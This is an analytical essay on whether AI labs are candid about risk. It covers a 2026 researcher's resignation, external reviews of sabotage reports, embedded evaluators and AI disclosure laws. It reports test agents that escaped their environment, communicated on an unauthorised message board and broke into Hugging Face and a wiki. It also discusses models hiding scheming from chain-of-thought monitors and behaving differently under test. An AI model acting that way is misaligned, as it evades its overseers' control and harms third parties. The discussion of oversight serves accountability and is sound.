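On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a thread of seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the thread had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation.

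In the third post, Coxon wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" with reporters, but that he had heard the same people admit in private that they were afraid. He did not name them or repeat what they had said.

Most of the thread argues against the race. Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to reach superintelligence first. CTech's *“Gambling with our lives”: Anthropic researcher quits over race to superintelligence* quotes his objection that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He thought that agreements between US labs to slow down had become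 more feasible, but that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, told Fortune (2026) that Coxon's thread was not blowing the whistle on either company, because it revealed no non-public information about their practices. The journalist Taylor Lorenz wanted "actual proof and receipts". Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for only four months, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

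Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argued that Coxon had held these fears long before he joined either lab and that a network of like-minded activists had helped to stage his exit. Ben Goertzel has spent decades trying to build AGI, so he is hardly a neutral critic. But if he is right about the timing, Coxon's own fear is weak evidence of what people learn inside a lab, though his report of what colleagues told him would be unaffected.

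Anthropic had issued no corporate response by the following day, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, but its researchers replied under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment science (how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend), wrote that "Jacob is correct" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, stressed that he was not speaking for his employer and wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

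Dario Amodei then said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building. paddo concluded that the two had never disagreed about the facts. That seems right, and it makes Coxon an awkward example of someone exposing what his company hides, since Amodei had already given his own odds of catastrophe in public. The fear also extended beyond the labs. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The survey question set no deadline, so Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years is considerably more alarming.

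The public gained corroboration. Before September, a sceptic could suppose that executives talked about extinction for effect while their engineers dismissed the idea. Three researchers have now described the reverse, at least at Anthropic. Their accounts are good evidence of what they themselves believe, but only second-hand evidence of what senior colleagues believe.

### What lawmakers did with the warning

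Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action within three days. Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill that would make developers build in a "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Casar would introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wanted "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

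House leaders showed little urgency. The House had four days of business left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) gave the thread much more credit. It reported that Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were backing a bill to let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that create catastrophic risks, and attributed their cooperation to the resignation. That attribution is doubtful, because the story appeared four days after Coxon's thread and senators from opposing parties seldom agree on the text of a bill so quickly.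 The thread may well have drawn more attention to the bill.

New York City moved faster: Julie Menin, the speaker of its council, called a hearing for 5 October and invited Coxon to testify alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to come after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, and that the council had subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which had not replied. The bills under consideration would require outside validation of some AI systems before deployment in the city, let people sue developers over some harms, and pay whistleblowers a share of the resulting fines.

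This record supports the democratic argument only in part. Lawmakers did respond to a plain warning from insiders, after years of similar warnings from outside experts. But because the warning was general, they had no agreed remedy, and members tended to favour proposals that suited their existing views. They would have learned more about which rules might work from test results and incident logs.

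### Do leaders say less than they believe?

Coxon accused executives of softening their language. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, founders of the AI company Conjecture, had made a harsher accusation in an October 2023 essay, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had met many people, in AI safety and outside it, who wanted progress towards AGI to stop but thought this was unachievable. These people publicly asked for something milder because they feared that politicians would otherwise stop taking them seriously, and they took care to avoid outright falsehoods. Leahy and Alfour still called this lying, because it predictably leaves listeners with false beliefs. They also thought it self-defeating, because everyone who softens their position makes it harder for the next person to speak plainly.

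Their definition combines lying, misleading with true statements, and withholding information, which are worth keeping apart. Suppose a lab tests a model ten times on a step in making a pathogen, and the model gives real help in three of the tests. The lab lies if it announces that the model never helped. It misleads with a true statement if it announces that "in most of our tests the model gave no useful help", hoping readers will stop worrying. It withholds information if it says nothing about the tests.

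Lying and misleading breach different duties. A liar breaks the duty not to assert what one believes to be false, which we owe to practically everyone we address. Someone who misleads without lying keeps that duty but breaks the duty not to plant false beliefs. Some philosophers regard this as less serious, because the listener draws the false conclusion and could have asked another question. Jennifer Saul argued in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading is generally no better than lying. Her view is persuasive for AI companies, since people reading a company's blog post can't question it as they would a speaker.

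Withholding information is wrong only if the speaker has a duty to inform, and we have no general duty to tell strangers what we know. Imposing a serious risk on people could plausibly create such a duty, as could making a promise. In its 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic wrote that if the evidence pointed to a scenario in which safety methods would fail, its role would be to "sound the alarm". If Anthropic reached that conclusion and kept quiet, it would be breaking its word as well as failing the public. The right-to-know argument is needed mainly to show that silence is wrong, because lying and misleading are wrong even if the public has no special claim on a company's knowledge.

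An executive who privately puts the risk of extinction at 20% and tells a reporter that "there are serious risks to manage" has not lied. Whether he has misled depends on what he expects the reporter to conclude. If the reporter asks for a number and he declines to give one, he is openly withholding it, and the reporter can print the refusal.

Leahy is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against extinction risk from AI. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* compares statements by Amodei and Altman with other things they have said or done. The entries are old (one of the latest concerns the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024), and several look weaker in context.

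One criticism pairs a statement that Anthropic "will not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities" with its boast that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "raises the industry bar for intelligence". The second quotation is genuine, but the first reads like a paraphrase. In the nearest passage of its 2023 statement, Anthropic said that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress on capabilities. Readers could easily take that as a promise to stay behind the frontier, and some did, so the charge that Anthropic misled people has some force, but the charge that it broke an explicit public promise does not.

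Another ControlAI entry contrasts Amodei's support for treating extinction risk as a global priority with lobbying for fines only after a catastrophe. In July 2024 Anthropic did ask California's legislators to amend SB 1047, an AI safety bill, to greatly narrow the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After the bill was amended, Amodei wrote to the governor in August that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. ControlAI leaves out the August letter. A person who sincerely fears extinction can still think a bill is badly drafted, but a company that simply wanted to avoid regulation would have lobbied in much the same way.

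ControlAI also contrasts Altman's remark in January 2023 that the worst case was "lights out for all of us" with a later claim that his worst fear was "industry impacts". The later claim seems to refer to his Senate testimony that May. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs, and Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that he had not answered. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". His first answer was evasive and his second was vague, but neither was false, and two weeks later he signed a public statement that warned of the risk of extinction.

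Most of ControlAI's entries pair alarming words with self-interested conduct. They suggest that leaders do less than their words imply, which is a different fault from saying less than they believe. The best evidence that leaders say less than they believe is still Coxon's report of private conversations. That report may fit others better than it fits Amodei, who has publicly put the odds of disaster as high as 25%.

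### Alarm as promotion

Other critics complain that AI companies warn the public too much. On 5 October 2026 Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei objecting to his "alarmist approach". Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning them that its product might lead to their extinction (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). He cited Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei's own 25%, and noted that investors were discussing a valuation close to $2 trillion, about 42 times the company's revenue. He wanted Amodei to say more about national security and how AI could defend against the threats he described.

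Moreno thought the warnings harmful. A more cynical view is that they help sell the product, because anything dangerous enough to threaten humanity must be powerful, and a buyer may feel safer getting it from the firm that worries most. In July, Crilly (2026) reported in *Security expert* that a security expert considered Anthropic's dire warnings about its own AI "pure hype". At the time, the company was presenting itself as the responsible alternative to OpenAI and xAI.

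Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026), an Associated Press analysis, described further advantages. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares and wanted to influence the rules before the midterm elections. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, expected the largest companies to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors and justify it on safety grounds. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction distracted from existing dangers, such as AI in weapons.

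Coxon anticipated the charge, writing that "this is not a marketing stunt". He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still owns equity in OpenAI, however. Giving up the Anthropic equity is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it isn't evidence that the executives who agreed with him were sincere, because they gave up nothing by agreeing.

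Coxon and Marks describe executives who are more worried about extinction in private than in public, whereas the hype theory implies that they would be calmer in private. Nor have the warnings obviously made things easier for Anthropic. In June 2026 the White House forced two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide, as The Next Web noted, though it is unclear whether Anthropic's own statements played any part in that decision. Amodei can still believe a warning and also know that it helps to sell shares. A commercial motive has no bearing on whether the danger is real, but it is a reason to look for independent evidence.

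The complaint does upset the familiar picture of frank insiders and a defensive company, which assumes that a company always wants its product to seem safe. An AI company can gain from making AI in general seem dangerous and still have good reason to be guarded about its own failures, which invite lawsuits and give rivals something to quote. Shoker lists "uncontrolled hacking incidents" among the subjects that talk of extinction pushes aside, and a company would have to explain such incidents in detail. Within weeks of Casar's complaint that Anthropic would not release its logs, Amodei publicly agreed with a man who fears human extinction.

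## The case for showing outsiders in confidence what insiders see

Logs like the ones Casar wanted from Anthropic can contain users' private messages or methods of attack, which is a good reason not to publish them. A company could instead show the full record to a regulator, or to an outside expert bound to secrecy, and give the public a summary that the expert has checked. Shareholders already accept a similar arrangement, in which auditors read a company's books in confidence and shareholders get the published accounts with the auditor's opinion.

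Showing outsiders this material in confidence addresses most of the companies' reasons for caution. A reviewer can read how a model helped with a step in making a pathogen, or how a company trains its models, without passing the details to an attacker or a rival. Confidential review offers less protection against lawsuits, because a plaintiff can subpoena a reviewer's files. How much the public benefits depends on whether the reviewer saw the passages that matter and is free to object when the public summary misleads.

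### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covers two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as planting a hidden weakness in code or skewing safety research. The report called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released two reviews alongside it, an internal one by Hubinger and a colleague and an external one by METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains how the external review worked.

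On 20 August Anthropic gave a small team at METR the full draft and its proposed redactions, so the team could see every cut and its replacement wording. The team could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel, but at first could not discuss it with the rest of METR. Anthropic also shared the draft internal review, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its danger thresholds.

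METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model in training for writing about scheming in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such a penalty could teach a model to hide thoughts of scheming instead of abandoning them. METR asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees read the answers. It also asked to interview employees who had not read them, to see whether their accounts would match. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its Slack and let METR contact them, and others, privately. METR completed only one interview before it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency.

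METR's follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic had apparently been mistaken about its own training, and the mistake might have reached the public if nobody outside had asked.

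Anthropic decided what to redact, and METR commented on how much had been cut, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the cuts were fairly balanced against the public's interest in knowing, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. The cuts were small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. They covered details of how the company filters data and trains models, how its models differ across generations, and how its internal research was going. METR agreed that publishing these details would plausibly help competitors. It asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted evidence about how much Opus 4 had improved on an earlier model, and the final report described the kind of evidence METR had seen. According to METR, no other redaction was material to its assessment.

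A non-disclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to read METR's review before publication. METR understood informally that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information and would not be approving the conclusions. Anthropic changed nothing in the review. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it published its objections. It thought the model could have learned to pursue bad goals without ever writing about them, and that Anthropic had overstated its ability to rule out the model recognising tests and behaving differently in them.

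An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Much of the drop came from Anthropic fixing issues METR had pointed out, so the public sees a tidier argument than the one Anthropic's staff first wrote.

METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time Anthropic shared five passages that it had cut from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR reviewed two texts, dated 11 February and 3 March, because the public version did not yet include the changes in the second. It promised to update its review if the final public text changed in ways that affected its opinions. Without such a promise, a company could obtain a favourable opinion on one document and publish another.

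METR has also tried the method on several companies at once, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, which gives readers most of what a checked summary can offer.

### Anthropic's current policy

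The 2025 review was practice for obligations that Anthropic expected to take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Announcing version 3.0 in February, Anthropic (2026) said that in certain circumstances outside experts would review unredacted or minimally redacted versions of its risk reports and publish their assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has separate rules on redactions, how reviewers are chosen, what they see and when, and what a review must contain.

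In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, the power to request an external review and to approve the choice of reviewers. Executives can therefore no longer pick a friendly reviewer without the trust's approval. But the trust is part of Anthropic's structure, and the company can rewrite its voluntary policy whenever it likes. The policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in under five months.

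### Altman's promise of "employee-like access"

Outsiders who review a finished report are brought in late. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders had usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Some of the worst risks arise earlier, while a company is training a model or using it internally. Apollo gave the example of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack, which METR later investigated.

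Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Altman then pledged on 12 September 2026 to give such evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work. The principles include time for the company to fix problems before the assessors publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

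On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings).

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
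| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

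Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes terms that give outsiders more access than they usually get, including raw chains of thought, at least one internal-only model, and a large number of transcripts from past training and testing. It also says that this access is not comparable to an employee's.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's Slack and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over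 time.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of assessors but noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI had not met that pledge by early December. It may still do so, since it calls this a first phase and plans a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027. Slack is the most important omission for anyone interested in internal candour.

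### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have each written part of the middle course into law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of California's law. The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice gives makers of the most capable models one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

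SB 53 forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model escaping its developer's control. The ban covers half-truths as well as lies, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and it doesn't require anyone to volunteer an opinion. An executive who gave a reporter a vague answer instead of a private estimate of the risk would probably not break the law. New York's attorney general can also seek penalties for false statements. The EU's closest rule protects regulators by letting the Commission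 fine a company that answers its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

Several legal duties target omissions. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But it must describe the nature of and reason for each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. New York's amended act follows the same model. California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through records requests.

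The internal-use summaries that officials receive come close to the middle course, but one large weakness is that the company writes them itself and SB 53 does not require an outside expert to compare them with the underlying records. The European code goes further. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model, and with some exceptions they must bring in independent evaluators. They publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk, so the regulator may know a great deal that the public does not.

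Deadlines for reporting incidents limit delay. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The European code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. These reports go to officials. Starting in 2027, Californians will get only an annual summary with the companies' names removed.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Apart from deaths, injuries and catastrophes, it covers a model deceiving its developer to evade control. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The intrusions that Anthropic disclosed to investors probably fall outside the definition, because Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own. Securities law may therefore have led Anthropic to disclose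 something that the AI safety law would not have made it disclose.

Whistleblower rules address both omissions and false statements by protecting the people who can point them out. SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and may not use a contract to stop them. New York's general labour law protects employees who report a danger to public health or safety to a supervisor or a public body. SB 53 does not protect someone who tells a journalist or an outside reviewer such as METR.

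That limit became important in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI called this a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not fired them for raising concerns. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they had acted within the working norms of the time and warned that "fear and unclear rules" would weaken outside accountability. One of them had been METR's technical contact for its Hugging Face investigation. Whoever is right, employees who work with outside reviewers need to know what they may say. Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) treats the firings as a warning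 against relying on the companies' own rules.

European law offers more protection. The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. This is the closest legal equivalent to the fourth principle of the "Right to Warn" letter. It is much less clear whether the directive would help a researcher employed in San Francisco.

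Maximum penalties differ widely. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on the figures in Moreno's letter, Anthropic's revenue is about $48 billion, so the Commission could fine it up to roughly $1.4 billion.

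Only California's attorney general can enforce the duties that SB 53 places on AI developers, so outside groups can do little more than complain. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI said that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Because the law holds companies to frameworks they write themselves, they have a reason to word them loosely.

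Bills in Congress would go further. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one in September 2025 that would make developers submit their most advanced models to a federal testing programme before deployment and hand over code and training data on request. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees nationwide who report a substantial danger to public safety, even if nobody has broken a law. These bills, like the one that Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune were reportedly backing, will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

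### Access, secrecy and scope

Reviewers at American labs still work by invitation. For many claims in the 2025 sabotage report, METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and it acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into Opus 4. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may come in and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Reviewers that hope to be invited back have a reason to go easy on the company. Money can add to that incentive. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly declined.

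Reviewers can partly protect themselves. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI apart from computing costs, equipment and desks, and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. In Dye's model, firms can hide bad news because outsiders aren't sure the firm has any information to disclose. A published refusal removes much of that doubt by showing that the information exists and the company withheld it. Legal powers offer a firmer remedy, since the European Commission can demand documents and appoint independent experts to examine a model without relying on the company's goodwill.

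Secrecy can also hide disagreement. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method for testing how dangerous its open models could become if someone retrained them. The review originally compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to show how the company had responded to one of METR's recommendations. OpenAI considers the contents of such drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR removed it, disclosed the removal, and said its conclusions were unchanged. The cut was small, but it removed an account of how OpenAI's position had changed between a private draft and the public paper, which readers would want an outsider to report.

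Apollo's terms restrict candour more directly. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says a monitoring system misses half of what it should catch, OpenAI can decline to confirm it. The rule has some merit, because a single engineer may be wrong, and people may talk more freely if nobody can quote them. Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI may not demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people with authority over management will read what the public can't.

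The hardest problem is scope, because an honest, independent reviewer can still look in the wrong place. In September Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted what METR and another research group, Redwood, could see in their audit. By December the same question had arisen over Apollo's pilot. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full assessment as "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and objected to Apollo going public while talks continued. Nightingale thought the access was too narrow to assess the claims OpenAI had assigned to Apollo. Even before the dispute, Apollo had said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible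 embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Chen's reply leaves room for wider access later, and outsiders cannot yet tell which account of the original agreement is right. They know about the disagreement only because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its review publicly, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". A narrow review with clearly stated limits is still useful, because the public learns something reliable about a training run if Apollo checks it properly. But a company may cite the review as evidence about things it did not cover. Faisal notes that OpenAI has argued against government-led oversight partly by saying that outside groups like Apollo can do the checking. A company that relies on that argument should not also decide how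 much those groups may check.

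## Was the public misled? The Hugging Face incident and Meta's chatbot rules

To prove that a company misled the public, one needs a dated public statement, evidence of what people in the company knew by then, and some sign that the speaker had been told. Outsiders rarely get all three from AI companies, but they have come close in two cases. OpenAI published a chronology of its own mistakes in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and in 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's rules on how its chatbots could talk to children.

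### Hugging Face, date by date

In July 2026, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied private code and data. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

Most of what outsiders know about the preceding weeks comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, so the main evidence of what its staff noticed is the company's own account. The press added two things in September. Reuters revealed a separate incident involving a German wiki, which Nolan (2026) followed up. Then, on 29 September, The New York Times described emails in which two employees had warned executives about monitoring; Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) is a shortened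 version of that story.

| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Two employees email executives that new models are not properly monitored in testing. Executives answer that tests must move quickly to keep releases on time | Nothing until 29 September, when the press reports the emails |
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and sees forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes the board on 5 August, and says on 26 August that a team had seen it |
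| 27 June | On-call staff trace a security alert to test agents using the board, and advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI discloses this on 26 August |
| 5 July | Security staff find an administrator-level break-in at an internal software library and take it offline. Hacking tests resume on 7 July | OpenAI discloses the break-in on 5 August |
| 16–17 July | Unaware of its role, OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | Hugging Face announces that it was attacked |
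| 19–20 July | A new alert leads investigators to OpenAI's own agents | No statement yet |
| 21 July | The investigation continues | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI has finished its technical report | OpenAI publishes it, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |
| Early September | Some employees have known for weeks that agents took over a German wiki | OpenAI confirms this after Reuters reports it |

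### The first statements

OpenAI seems to have been unaware of its role, rather than hiding it, during the five days between Hugging Face's announcement and its own admission. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that on 20 July OpenAI's investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among their agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but it had already done so. A company hiding its role would hardly have taken the evidence to its victim. OpenAI went public the next day.

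Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that Altman announced "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" and that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI also named the benchmark used in the test, ExploitGym, and said that it had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, according to Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber security incident*.

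The word "unprecedented" in the July statement has held up worst. An attack on another company may well have been new, but sixteen days earlier OpenAI's security staff had dealt with a break-in at the software library its test agents used. The public learned of the break-in on 5 August, when OpenAI staff gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported it as news. The July statement had left out the break-in, delaying its disclosure by about two weeks, and anyone reading the statement would have taken the attack for the first sign of trouble.

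OpenAI had a fair excuse for part of that fortnight. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that the company had promised a technical report once its review was complete, and that Brockman had dodged journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. The next day Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who wanted to know whether the model had crossed the "Critical" line in OpenAI's own safety rules. Such a judgement takes time. But security staff had already investigated the earlier break-in, and OpenAI had reported the flaw behind it to the software's developer on 6 July, so the company could have mentioned the break-in briefly.

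Hugging Face published a technical account with code on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's. According to Fortune (2026), the account supported OpenAI's claim that the agents were pursuing their test and not trying to do damage. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had to reconstruct the behaviour of a huge number of agents and faced more legal risk, but it shows that publishing some detail within two weeks was possible.

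Reporting on the Black Hat talk, Fortune (2026) said that OpenAI had discovered the agents' messages in early July and shut the operation down. But according to OpenAI's August account, the leaders handling the July break-in did not know about the message board, and rebuilding the software happened to wipe it. Either the speakers made the July response sound more deliberate than it was, or Fortune misunderstood them. OpenAI put a video of the talk online, so this smaller discrepancy is one of the few possible contradictions in the case that anyone can check.

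### Two reports on 26 August

OpenAI published its technical report together with a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR researchers and one from Redwood, came out the same day. Neither METR nor Redwood had seen OpenAI's report in advance. The page counts below come from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

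| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages, plus the post | 91 pages |
| Period | May to late July, with plans for the future | Mostly 7–13 July |
| Evidence | The company's own records, with outside advisers | Over 70,000 agent messages and files, and about 1,300 agent transcripts |
| Agents' reasoning | Almost none quoted in the report; more than a dozen excerpts in the post | Up to thirty verbatim excerpts, others paraphrased |
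| What staff knew | A few sentences, with no names or quotations | Outside the agreed scope |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | OpenAI could redact anything non-public beyond the scope and terms |

OpenAI's report is a chronology of technical events followed by a plan of action. It is frank about some embarrassing facts, including that on-call staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. But one heading states that tests like ExploitGym took place "in a secure environment", and a few pages later the report describes agents breaking out of it.

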